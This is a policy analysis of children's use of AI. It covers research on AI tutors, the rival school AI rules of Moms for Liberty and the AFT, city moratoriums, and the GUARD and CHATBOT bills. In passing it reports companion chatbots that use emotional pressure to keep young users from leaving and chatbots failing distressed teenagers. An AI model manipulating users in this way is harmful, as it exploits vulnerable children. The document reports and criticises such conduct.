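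Among the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 described a randomized trial or a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that were not randomly assigned but can still be compared fairly. A language model first sorted the papers, then researchers read 97 of them and accepted 32. They added these to 20 from the earlier review. Most papers in the collection have not been peer reviewed, and the automated sorting may have missed some good ones.

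Of the 52 papers, 42 examined AI that students use themselves. The larger problem for anyone making decisions about schools is that most of the new student studies involved college students. Only five of them took place in American schools, and the earlier review had none.

Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand something than when they use it to produce the work, and that neither use helps consistently. The clearest evidence of harm comes from how students perform once they no longer have AI. In one study in the review, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared text problems on an online math platform, which students can easily paste into ChatGPT, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, students began spending less time practicing the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse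 on the text problems, relative to the graph problems, on supervised tests where cheating was difficult. They had probably been skipping the practice that would have taught them the material.

Chatbots designed to tutor students with hints instead of answers do not always teach better than ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that Turkish high school students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who practiced with a tutor built around hints and guidance from teachers. But Cao and colleagues (2026) found that 199 American college students learned more when the chatbot gave them the answer and an explanation immediately than when it made them work through hints first. In German middle schools, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) found that a general chatbot and a version with added study prompts produced similar results.

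Small design details can determine whether an AI tutor helps. When Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added one to a math program for American middle school students, it improved their performance on the practiced material only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students showed no significant overall gain on a later test. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) found that American high school students remembered more from an interactive AI textbook than from an ordinary digital one, both immediately and several days later. No study has yet shown that the gains last much longer.

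Students often like AI tools even when they learn nothing extra from them, so satisfaction surveys are a bad way to choose one. Favorable research summaries need similar caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. The audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. All 39 studies had reported positive results, which is itself suspicious because the results of individual experiments are mixed.

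Students can also be harmed when only their teachers use AI. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary teachers in Turkey an AI tool, and the teachers mostly used it to generate materials that they hardly revised. Their students became less motivated, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Students of the weaker teachers also scored lower on tests. Other trials have found that AI saves teachers time on lesson planning and helps them give more feedback, so the harm may come from teachers accepting the output without much thought.

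### What the evidence supports for each kind of chatbot

The case for restrictions is strongest for companion chatbots. Their designers want users to grow attached, some of the chatbots use emotional pressure to keep people from leaving, and the young people most involved with them tend to have the least support elsewhere. Nobody has shown that companion chatbots harm the average child who tries one, and there are no good figures on how often they cause serious harm. But the known benefits come from short trials of specially designed tools with young adults, so if a law such as the proposed GUARD Act kept children off commercial companion apps, they would lose little that research has shown to be valuable. This argument rests on caution, which is reasonable when the possible harm includes a child's death.

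General chatbots are harder to judge because children use them for so many things. Looking up a fact or checking an essay carries little obvious danger, and the evidence that ordinary use makes people lonelier comes from a recent study that was not about children. The serious risk is in long, private conversations with a child in distress, where OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards may fail. The evidence supports stronger protection in those conversations, including a way to bring in an adult, more clearly than it supports keeping all teenagers off ChatGPT. It also suggests that age limits based on a typed birth date do very little.

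For AI tutors used in schools, the main documented risk is that children learn less. The lawsuits over suicide and sexual content involve products that children used on their own. A tutor that sticks to schoolwork and lets teachers read the conversations removes some of the conditions behind those cases, but it could still waste children's time or do their thinking for them. A school considering one has reason to test whether its students do better when they later work without the AI, because the developer's label and the students' enthusiasm aren't reliable guides.

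## What rules does each group want for AI in schools?

Moms for Liberty wants schools to get a parent's written agreement before a child uses AI. The AFT wants to keep student-facing AI out of elementary schools whether or not parents agree, and to let older students use it only under a teacher's supervision. Either approach would slow the spread of AI in classrooms, and the two groups have similar views on the role of teachers. But they disagree about who should decide whether a child uses AI, so an elementary student whose parents agree could use it under Moms for Liberty's rule but not under the AFT's.

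### The Moms for Liberty toolkit

In a February 12 op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence Is Here for Your Children*, Descovich (2026) wrote that Moms for Liberty was releasing its proposals that week. The toolkit includes a policy for school boards to adopt, a model bill for state legislatures, a pledge, and a sample speech for parents to give at board meetings. The policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, contains the detailed rules for districts.

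Under the policy, a school may not "require or permit" a student to use AI in lessons or school activities until a parent has given written opt-in consent, so a teacher could not let a willing student try a chatbot in class without that consent. Parents may withdraw consent at any time, even for a single assignment or test, and the school may not then mark the student down or withhold core lessons. The policy does not specify whether parents must sign separately for every tool. It requires "case-specific" consent only for biometric data, so one form a year would probably be enough for everything else.

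At least once a year, the district must also tell parents in writing which AI tools it has approved, who supplies them, what each tool is for and what kinds of student data it collects. The list could be long, because the policy defines AI as "any software system that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence". That includes ChatGPT, but also kinds of software that schools used long before chatbots, such as math programs that choose the next problem based on a student's earlier answers and, arguably, grammar checkers.

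Several clauses protect the teacher's job. AI may not replace a certified teacher in core instruction or assign final grades. Students may use it only as a supplement, under a teacher's direct supervision, and may use generative AI for graded work only if a teacher has authorized it for a defined purpose. The policy does allow automated grading if a person meaningfully reviews the result. Curmudgucation's *The AI Task Force and Moms For Liberty* (2026), a post on an education blog that is usually scornful of the group, objected that AI should assign no grades at all. But it called the clause on replacing teachers a blunter defense of human teaching than anything the Trump administration had offered.

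The clause most likely to cause trouble requires a certified teacher to review and approve all AI-generated instructional content before students use it. A teacher can do this for a worksheet, but an AI tutor writes each reply while the student waits, so no teacher can approve it in advance. Read literally, the clause forbids live AI tutors even for children whose parents have consented. Moms for Liberty probably did not intend this, since Descovich has said AI should support individualized learning, but a school board that adopted the policy would have to decide what the clause meant.

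Under the policy, the district may collect only the data that an approved educational purpose requires. The data belongs to the student and parent, and nobody may sell it or use it for advertising. Facial recognition, voiceprints and emotional analysis each need a parent's written consent for the particular case. The policy also forbids systems that sort students by political beliefs, religious beliefs or personal values, even with a parent's consent.

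Moms for Liberty is less consistent about emotional uses of AI. When it launched the toolkit, it listed among its core principles that schools must not use AI for mental health services, psychological profiling or social-emotional learning. Social-emotional learning means lessons on managing feelings and getting along with others, which many conservative activists see as a way for schools to shape children's values. Yet the policy allows psychological and emotional assessments if parents explicitly consent, and it has no clause on counseling or social-emotional lessons, so a school board that adopted it word for word would not get the ban the group says it wants.

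School boards that sign the Moms for Liberty pledge would promise to uphold parents' right to direct their children's education and to make any AI policy respect parental authority. "A proclamation isn't binding, but good grief, it's representing teachers," Descovich said in Daily Caller News Foundation's *You Can’t Stop AI In Schools*. She called the toolkit "a unifying issue" that should not be partisan. Her group also signed the White House's separate *Pledge to America’s Youth*, a promise to provide resources for AI education, as did Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

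The board policy includes few ways to enforce its rules. The superintendent approves tools and oversees compliance, and contracts must require vendors to follow the rules. The model bill is much tougher. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, it would let a state withdraw funding from schools that don't comply and would expose them to legal action.

### Versions in state legislatures

On February 24, twelve days after Descovich's op-ed, two South Carolina representatives introduced a bill that matches the board policy almost word for word. The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5253* (2026) has the same definition of AI, the same ban on requiring or permitting AI use without opt-in consent, and the same requirement that teachers approve AI-generated content in advance. It would make compliance a condition of taking part in state-funded education programs and let parents sue for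 damages or a court order. The bill does not name Moms for Liberty, but the wording is so similar that one text was probably based on the other, or both on a common source.

Oklahoma has enacted a milder law. The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) requires a yearly disclosure with the same five items as the South Carolina bill, in nearly the same words, and also protects students from academic penalties if their parents refuse. But it is an opt-out law, so parents must object in writing. The governor approved it in May, according to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734* (2026), and it took effect on July 1.

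The difference in default matters because many parents never return school forms. Their children would go without AI under the South Carolina bill but would use it under the Oklahoma law. The Oklahoma law sets no fines and gives parents no right to sue. It does require an educator to review AI output before using it in instruction or feedback, so a live AI tutor raises the same difficulty there as under the Moms for Liberty policy.

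Florida, the home state of Moms for Liberty, was considering a rule in July that would require schools to tell parents which AI tools they had approved and in which grades and subjects students would use them (The Capitolist, 2026). Parents could opt a child in or out, and those who opted out would receive information about alternatives without AI.

### Treating AI like a drug

In a speech to the White House task force on AI education two months before the toolkit came out, Descovich had asked for something more demanding. The group's page with her speech, *AI In Education Task Force Meeting Remarks*, is dated December 11, 2026, but her February 2026 op-ed mentions the meeting, so the year must be 2025.

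Descovich told the task force that AI "must be treated like a drug" and could help at the right dose after testing, trials, safety checks and approvals. She said companies making AI products for children should have to prove them safe and effective, disclose side effects and long-term risks, and pay for research on how AI affects children's development. She also called for clinical trials, licensing, crisis intervention systems, limits on addictive design, and parental control over access and the algorithm.

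The comparison with medicine implies that parental consent is not enough. A drug company cannot sell a family an unapproved medicine, even if the parents are willing to try it. A regulator first decides which medicines may be sold, and parents choose among those. If AI products for children worked the same way, a family could not use an untested AI tutor even if it wanted to. That would be closer to the AFT's approach than to the toolkit, which lets a superintendent approve a tool without any evidence that it works.

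Licensing is also hard to reconcile with the warning against replacing parents with government, which Descovich praised in March. A licensing agency would overrule some parents, even if it did not replace them. Descovich has not explained who would run the trials or issue the licenses, so this part of her program is still more an analogy than a rule.

### The AFT's ten points

Weingarten presented the AFT's plan in her speech at the National Press Club on May 27. Four of its ten points are long-standing union goals for schools in general: active learning, a foundation in literacy, numeracy and civics, student well-being, and adequate funding. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, noted that the previous summer the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies building AI for schools, but was now trying to keep much of their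 work away from students.

The plan's first rule would keep children from prekindergarten through second grade (roughly ages 4 to 8) off screens at school, even for tests, unless there is a compelling reason, such as support for a student with special needs. According to Tech Policy Press, Utah was the only state with a comparable law when Weingarten spoke, and that law covers kindergarten through third grade. To support the rule, Weingarten cited an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, in which national reading and math scores tended to fall after states expanded classroom technology. She acknowledged that this was a correlation. The analysis also concerns laptops and tablets in general, so it supports a rule about AI only indirectly.

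The AI rule would extend to higher grades, barring student-facing AI throughout elementary school, which in most districts ends with fifth grade, at about age 11. Weingarten gave two reasons: preventing harm and building skills such as persistence and forming relationships. Better safeguards alone would not remove the union's objection, because the second reason would apply even to a perfectly safe AI tutor. A child who gets instant help from software may get less practice at struggling with a problem or asking a person.

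In middle and high school, educators would have to supervise all student-facing AI. Weingarten did not define supervision, which could mean anything from watching students' screens to assigning a tool and checking the results later. The AFT's news summary of the speech includes outside comments that give some idea of what supporters consider acceptable. Joshua Cowen, an education policy professor at Michigan State University, saw some value in students using AI to find facts for research, with proper guardrails. Sari Beth Rosenberg, a New York history teacher, objected to AI doing students' work for them.

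Companion chatbots are the only products the plan would ban outright for teenagers. In the speech, Weingarten said the ban should last "until at least age 16", but the union's one-page summary gives the limit as "through age 16", which would include 16-year-olds. The total ban she called for would require a law that applies to the companies.

Weingarten said she was not calling for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire". That is a fair description of her plan for high schools, but in elementary schools it would ban any AI that students use themselves. She also said that parents "must have a real say", but none of the plan's ten points gives parents the right to consent or opt out. The plan does promise to support educators in making classroom decisions about technology.

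The union wants a "gold standard" for privacy and safety that companies must meet before they can work in schools. Sparks reported in May that AI companies were slow to sign on fully because they would have to change their products. The union's plan also calls for a research consortium that the technology industry does not fund. Descovich disagrees and wants the companies to pay for the research. Her approach has the advantage of charging those who profit, but a company that pays for a study of its own product has an interest in the result. An independent agency could avoid much of that problem by collecting the money and choosing the researchers itself.

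Unlike Moms for Liberty, the AFT has a way to enforce rules on AI, through the contracts its affiliates negotiate with school districts. The St. Paul teachers' union, for example, recently included language on AI in its contract, and Weingarten expected the subject to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year. In July, the union's delegates voted to campaign for the plan and to seek AI protections in labor contracts, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026).

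### The two programs compared

| | Moms for Liberty | AFT |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Each child's parents, among tools the superintendent has approved | Age limits apply to everyone; above them, educators decide |
| **Ages** | The same consent rule in every grade | No screens through grade 2; no student-facing AI in elementary school; no companion chatbots until at least 16 |
| **What is banned for everyone** | Sorting students by beliefs or values; AI replacing teachers in core instruction; AI assigning final grades | Student-facing AI in elementary school; unsupervised AI after that; companion chatbots below the age limit |
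| **Data** | Minimum collection; families own the data; no sale; case-by-case consent for biometrics | A safety and privacy standard that every school provider must meet |
| **Teachers** | Supervise AI use and approve AI-generated content in advance | Supervise AI use, have a say over classroom technology, and keep rights to their work |
| **Social-emotional uses** | Banned in the group's principles, but the board policy allows emotional assessments with consent | Companion chatbots banned; no separate rule on social-emotional lessons |
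| **Enforcement** | Loss of funding and legal action under the model bill | Exclusion of companies that fail the standard; union contracts |

Both groups want a teacher in charge when students use AI, and this is where their programs agree most closely. Moms for Liberty accuses teachers' unions of dividing families, but it has written rules that a union could readily put in a contract. The groups have almost nothing in common on age limits, because Moms for Liberty's policy sets none.

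### Three cases

If a school offered an AI reading tutor to a 7-year-old (usually a first or second grader) and the parents agreed, the Moms for Liberty policy would probably allow it, as long as a teacher supervised and the tutor only supplemented ordinary reading lessons. Many reading tutors listen to children read aloud, and the parents would have to give separate signed consent if the software stored voiceprints. A tutor that picked from passages a teacher had already approved would satisfy the rule on AI-generated content, but one that composed its own replies would not, at least on a literal reading.

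The AFT would oppose both the tablet and the AI tutor, whatever the parents wanted, because it considers the child too young for screens and student-facing AI. If the child had a disability, the AFT's exception for special needs might allow the tablet. It is unclear whether the exception would also allow the tutor, because Weingarten stated it only for screens.

If the parents of a 13-year-old refuse a chatbot assignment, the Moms for Liberty policy is the stricter of the two. The school could not require or even permit the student to do the assignment with AI, and could not lower the student's grade for the refusal, so in practice the teacher would have to set different work. Under the AFT's plan, the student is old enough for supervised AI and the parents have no stated right to refuse, though a sympathetic teacher might well choose to excuse the student. In Oklahoma, state law would let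 the parents opt out.

The most worrying case is a 15-year-old talking to a companion app on a school laptop. Descovich told the Daily Caller News Foundation that parents had told her group AI companions were sexualizing children "as young as 10 and 11" on school laptops during school hours. She gave no details that would let anyone check this. If it is happening, her group's policy does little about it. The consent rule covers AI in lessons and school activities, but not a student's private chats. The superintendent must approve AI tools before the district uses them, which would give the school a reason to block the app, but the policy doesn't mention companion chatbots or require a filter.

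The AFT would ban the app for this student on any device, even with the parents' permission. Moms for Liberty would presumably also want it off the laptop, but its policy would not prevent the student from using it at home if the parents had no objection. One clause states that the policy does not limit parental authority. Descovich's call for crisis safeguards and limits on addictive design would still apply to the company.

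Opt-in consent protects a child whose parents are wary, but not one whose parents sign without understanding the risk. A ban protects both, but it overrules parents who have good reasons to say yes. The dispute is about which of these problems is worse. The case for consent is weaker when parents cannot easily judge what they are agreeing to. In March, Education Week (2026) reported on research in which mothers struggled to understand how AI collects data. Consent makes more sense for a reading program that parents can try themselves than for a companion chatbot, whose worst replies may come only after months of private conversation.

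### New York and Los Angeles

The country's two largest school districts have chosen bans. On September 2, 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, along with a screen-time policy. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). Education Week reported that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students the same month, after limiting screens in the spring.

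Both cities followed the AFT in deciding for everyone, but they applied their rules to older students than the union proposed. New York's moratorium extends about three grades beyond the AFT's elementary school ban, and the one in Los Angeles includes high school students, whom the union would allow to use AI under supervision. New York's rule is narrower than the Moms for Liberty policy in that it covers only generative AI. Schools in New York could keep using a math program that selects problems without writing text, and they would not need a consent form.

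Under the moratorium, the 7-year-old's parents could not get a generative AI reading tutor from a New York public school. The 13-year-old, who is probably in seventh or eighth grade, would have no chatbot assignment to refuse. The moratorium would not cover a 15-year-old who had started high school, but the school could still block the companion app under other rules.

The city announced the moratorium before settling details that affect how it works in practice. Days before classes began, it was still unclear which tools the moratorium would affect, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). This gap is serious because companies have added generative features to ordinary search engines, word processors and learning programs. A school can refuse to buy an AI tutor more easily than it can remove every AI feature from software it already uses.

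### Objections and replies

Critics of a ban can argue that it takes useful tutoring away from children who need it. Before the moratorium, some New York City superintendents said an AI tool was improving learning by giving students instant feedback and suggesting discussion questions to teachers. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that test scores at schools using it had risen faster than at others in the same districts. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because schools that adopt a new tool early may differ in other ways, such as having more energetic principals.

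Supporters of restrictions can reply that research has not shown that AI tutors help consistently, and that few good studies have looked at young children. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that has funded Moms for Liberty, argued in March that researchers did not yet know enough about AI, or how to protect students from it, to justify adopting it widely in classrooms. That argument supports a general restriction better than a consent form, because a parent reading a one-page notice will not know whether a tool is safe if researchers do not.

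The effect of a ban depends largely on what a child would get instead. Some parents told the Daily Caller News Foundation that when they asked for extra help for their children, schools suggested AI learning tools instead of human tutors. Most of those parents would be pleased if a ban led their district to hire a tutor, but if the district had no money, the child might get no help at all. The AFT's plan includes increasing school funding to address this, but that is much harder to achieve than a ban.

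Restrictions may also widen the gap between richer and poorer students. TeachAI's *Toolkit Principles*, part of a guide for schools writing AI policies, asks education leaders to consider both students who have AI at home and those who depend on school for it. Students who have AI at home would keep it under a school ban. Opt-in consent could divide students within a classroom. A child whose parent would have agreed might miss out because the parent works nights or cannot read the form.

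The AFT can answer that young children lose little by waiting, and that older students would still learn about AI in supervised lessons. This argument is persuasive for a 7-year-old, but less so for a 17-year-old in Los Angeles who is about to look for a job. Moms for Liberty addresses part of the problem by requiring schools to teach the core material to students who opt out. But if the AI tool turned out to be very good, those students would still be at a disadvantage, even with equal access to the ordinary lesson.

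Paperwork is mainly a problem with the rules Moms for Liberty wants. A district would have to identify every program that met a very broad definition of AI, track each family's answer, and prepare other work for students without permission. A middle school teacher with 120 students might have a dozen who could not use a tool on a given day, and that group could change whenever a parent withdrew consent. The Senate HELP Committee's *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act* addresses this kind of burden. The bill would create a seal for schools with strong privacy practices and direct the education secretary to consult states and districts on using opt-outs appropriately and minimizing instructional burdens.

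A single yearly form would reduce the paperwork, as would a narrower definition of AI that left out spelling checkers and similar software. Oklahoma's opt-out rule takes even less work because schools track only the families who object, but it gives up the prior permission that Moms for Liberty cares about most. A ban needs almost no forms, but the AFT's plan would take teachers' time in other ways, since they would have to supervise every use of AI in the later grades and test the youngest children without screens.

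Students with disabilities are the hardest group for either program to accommodate. Some rely on software that reads text aloud, turns speech into writing or simplifies difficult passages, and much of it now uses AI. Federal law entitles these students to the assistive technology that their individual education plans require. Under the AFT's plan, a second grader with dyslexia could have a tablet as an exception but might not be allowed the AI that makes it useful. Weingarten could fix this by extending the special-needs exception to AI that students use directly, and the union has no obvious reason to object.

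Moms for Liberty's consent rule causes these families less trouble, because parents who want the software can agree to it. The requirement that teachers approve AI-generated content in advance is a bigger obstacle. A program that simplifies a page for a student during class produces new instructional text that no teacher has seen, so without an exception the policy would forbid it even if the parents, teacher and student all wanted it.

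## Which federal bills would limit children's access, and who supports them?

School rules do not cover apps on a child's own phone, but Congress can regulate the companies that make them. In 2026, two bills on minors' use of chatbots advanced through Senate committees. The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots, even with a parent's consent. The CHATBOT Act would let minors use chatbots if a parent consented, and would give parents ways to supervise them. The AFT is listed as a supporter of the CHATBOT Act, which is a little surprising because the bill relies on parental choice, a cause usually associated with Moms for Liberty. Moms for Liberty does not appear on the published lists of the bill's supporters, but those lists are incomplete.

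### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with one other Republican and four Democrats. By May 2026 it had 19 cosponsors, 13 of them Democrats. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill and passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The new text, which went to the full Senate in May, is in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026).

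The ban's reach depends on how the bill defines an AI companion. A companion must be a chatbot, meaning a program that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that are not fully predetermined. Programs that can't respond outside a narrow purpose don't count, which probably exempts an airline's customer service bot and may exempt an AI tutor that sticks to schoolwork. The chatbot must also simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user and meet at least one of two tests. One is that it expresses lasting affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The other is that it has a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

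Character.AI's chatbots would clearly qualify, but ChatGPT is harder to classify. The definition depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than its intended purpose, so a general chatbot that responds warmly when a teenager confides in it every night might count. This breadth is useful because ChatGPT was the chatbot in Adam Raine's case, but it leaves companies unsure whether they must check the age of every user of a general chatbot or whether training the model to steer away from emotional conversations would be enough.

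A company with a companion chatbot would have to require every user to have an account. On the day the law took effect, it would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults. It would also have to check new users when they signed up and repeat the check periodically. The company could accept an identity document, or age information from a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store if that information came from a verified document. It could also use "any other commercially reasonable method", which might include a face scan that estimates age, but a typed birth date would not be enough. It could hire another firm to do the checks but would remain liable for mistakes.

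If the age check showed that a user was a minor, the company would have to block them from all its AI companions. The bill has no exception for parental consent and no appeal process for adults misidentified as minors.

Other rules would apply to all chatbots, including when adults use them. The chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system. It would also have to regularly notify users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It could not claim to be human or a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer.

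The bill would create two federal offenses. The first is offering the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them sexual material. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term. The U.S. attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the age-check, disclosure and access rules. One such penalty would be trivial for OpenAI, but if a court counted each underage account as a violation, a company with 1,000 of them could owe up to $250 million. State attorneys general could seek only a court order to stop a violation, and the bill gives families no right to sue.

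The committee narrowed the bill considerably. The original is the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), and the main differences are these:

| | Introduced in October 2025 | Passed by the committee in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI companion** | A human-like chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction through its behavior or persona |
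| **Who must prove their age** | Users of any chatbot | Users of companion chatbots |
| **Notice that the chatbot is AI** | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| **Sexual content offense** | A chatbot that "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct | A chatbot that engages minors in it or gives them sexual material |
| **Suicide and violence offense** | A chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces them, whatever the user's age | A chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
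| **Who can commit the offenses** | Anyone who designs, develops or offers the chatbot | Only those who offer it to the public |
| **Maximum fine** | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The change to age checks matters most, because the original bill would have required adults to prove their age before asking ChatGPT for a recipe. The change to the suicide offense could matter in court, because "induces" is harder to prove than "encourages". A chatbot that gave a suicidal teenager dangerous information without urging him to act on it might not meet the new test.

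### The CHATBOT Act

Two days before the Judiciary Committee voted, four senators introduced a bill with a different approach, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026). They were Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, amended the bill in August, so some details of the original may have changed.

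Under the bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. For a user aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent", a standard from existing children's privacy law. It would also have to offer the parent a family account, but the parent could decline it and still let the teenager use the chatbot. A parent could withdraw consent later, and the company would then have to disable the account.

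A family account would let parents limit their child's time with the chatbot and turn off purchases, notifications and rewards such as badges. Parents could also stop the chatbot from sending unprompted messages and decide how long it could use what the child had told it. They could view a full record of the child's conversations and use tools to analyze it, and they would get an alert if the child tried to get around the controls.

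Companies would have to start each of these settings at its most protective level. If a teenager's parent consented but did not open a family account, most of the settings would stay locked at that level. This part of the original bill is poorly drafted. The most protective time limit is presumably zero minutes, so the bill, read literally, would give the teenager an account that never works, which the sponsors can't have intended.

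The controls would deal with some manipulative designs better than others. They would stop a companion app from sending a midnight message saying it misses the user. But De Freitas and colleagues found that apps also apply emotional pressure when replying to a user's goodbye. None of the listed settings would turn off those replies, although a time limit would at least end the conversation.

The advertising ban has a similar gap. It would bar companies from using a minor's personal data to target ads, but the original text allows ads that respond to the minor's latest prompt. A chatbot could apparently show a 15-year-old an age-appropriate ad related to a worry she had just typed in. A separate bill from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would ban all chatbot advertising to minors.

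The bill also covers fewer companies than its sponsors' descriptions suggest. It applies to services that provide a chatbot "as its primary function", which includes ChatGPT and Character.AI but perhaps not a chatbot inside Instagram, whose main function is social media. Meta's internal rules once allowed romantic conversations with children, so leaving out Instagram's chatbot would be a serious omission if the August amendments kept this limit. The GUARD Act has no such limit. The CHATBOT Act excludes educational products, which leaves AI tutors to states and school districts.

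The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the CHATBOT Act. State attorneys general could also sue over violations of its family account and consent rules, and could seek damages for residents, which the GUARD Act would not let them do. The law would take effect a year after enactment and would commission a National Science Foundation study of how chatbots affect young people's relationships, including the effects of flattery.

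On August 5 the Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said that companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if there was a family account, notify the parents. These additions fix the original bill's biggest weakness, which was that it gave parents a record of dangerous conversations but did little to make them less dangerous.

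### A 14-year-old with a willing parent

Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to a character on a companion app most evenings, and her mother knows and doesn't mind. If the GUARD Act became law, the company would freeze her account 180 days later. Because she could not prove that she was an adult, she would lose access to all the company's companions, even with her mother's permission. Her mother could still open an account with her own identity document and hand over the phone. The bill has no penalty for parents who do this, and the company might never notice.

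Under the CHATBOT Act, the company would have to ask her mother whether the girl could keep talking to the character. If her mother refused or never responded, the company would have to close the account and delete the girl's data. Her mother could read everything the girl wrote if they used a family account, but otherwise her mother would see nothing and the girl couldn't control most of the settings.

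The CHATBOT Act would be the stricter bill if the girl only wants help with algebra. It would require her mother's consent, while the GUARD Act would let her use ChatGPT without an age check as long as the chatbot did not behave like a companion.

If a child told a chatbot that she wanted to die, the amended CHATBOT Act would require the company to refer her to a crisis service. The company would also have to alert a parent, but only if there was a family account. RAND found that most young people who sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody, so a parent who signed the consent form but skipped the family account would give up the bill's most valuable protection. The GUARD Act requires no alert. It relies on keeping children away from AI companions, which would not help a child who confided in a general chatbot that fell outside the bill's definition of a companion.

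A child could more easily get away with lying about her age under the CHATBOT Act than under the GUARD Act, which would require her to produce evidence of her age. Under the CHATBOT Act, companies would have duties only toward users they knew were minors, or whom a reasonable person would have recognized as minors from the circumstances. A girl who claimed to be 19 and never mentioned school might go undetected.

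Congress could pass both bills, since neither text prevents it. A child would then be barred from companion chatbots and need a parent's permission for others. The two principles, a ban and parental consent, conflict only over whether a parent can approve the use of companions. The case for a ban is also strongest for companions. For ordinary chatbots, parental consent with good default settings is more proportionate.

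### Where the AFT and Moms for Liberty stand

The AFT has supported the CHATBOT Act, a Republican-led bill, since its sponsors introduced it in April, when Senator Curtis's office listed the union among the supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* still listed the union in August. The same list includes Concerned Women for America, the American Principles Project, Citizens for Renewing America and the America First Policy Institute, conservative groups that oppose the AFT on most other subjects.

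The reasons for the AFT's support are less clear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* includes no statement from the union. The bill is also weaker than the ban on companion chatbots that Weingarten proposed a month later, because the bill would let a 13-year-old use one with a parent's consent. The union may see the bill as a start, which is how Schiff described it. Weingarten's proposal is closer to the GUARD Act, which would also ban companion chatbots for children, though its ban would last until 18.

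Moms for Liberty does not appear on either list or among the statements, but that is only weak evidence that it has not endorsed the CHATBOT Act. Curtis's list ends with "and many others", and the collection of statements includes groups missing from both lists, such as the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. The committee does not seem to have compiled the collection very carefully, since one statement praises a different bill, about government pressure on social media companies. In early April, before the CHATBOT Act existed, Descovich put off federal lobbying until 2027.

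The CHATBOT Act matches much of what Descovich has asked for. It would require a parent's consent before a child uses AI, give parents control of the settings, and limit addictive design. Curtis said the bill would ensure that "parents—not algorithms—hold the reins", which is close to Descovich's line about the keys to the AI toolbox. Politicians and activists often use such phrases, so the resemblance does not suggest coordination.

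The GUARD Act would be harder for Moms for Liberty to support, because it overrules parents. Descovich's comparison of AI to a drug could justify overruling them, but she also praised the warning against replacing parents with government, which would count against the bill. The CHATBOT Act lists do not show where either group stands on the GUARD Act.

Supporters of the same bill can have different reasons for backing it. In its statement, Concerned Women for America complained that chatbots expose minors to "false gender ideology" as well as sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. The AFT would reject the complaint about gender ideology but share the other two. Both organizations can support a bill about consent and settings because it lets each family decide which conversations are harmful, but they would probably disagree over a bill that listed forbidden subjects.

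### Objections to age checks and bans

Hawley argues for the GUARD Act on the grounds that the danger calls for "bright-line rules". *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, also quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, as saying that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". The surveys do not support a figure that high. In Gallup's, only a third of respondents had ever used AI as a companion, and many of them would not call it a substitute for friends.

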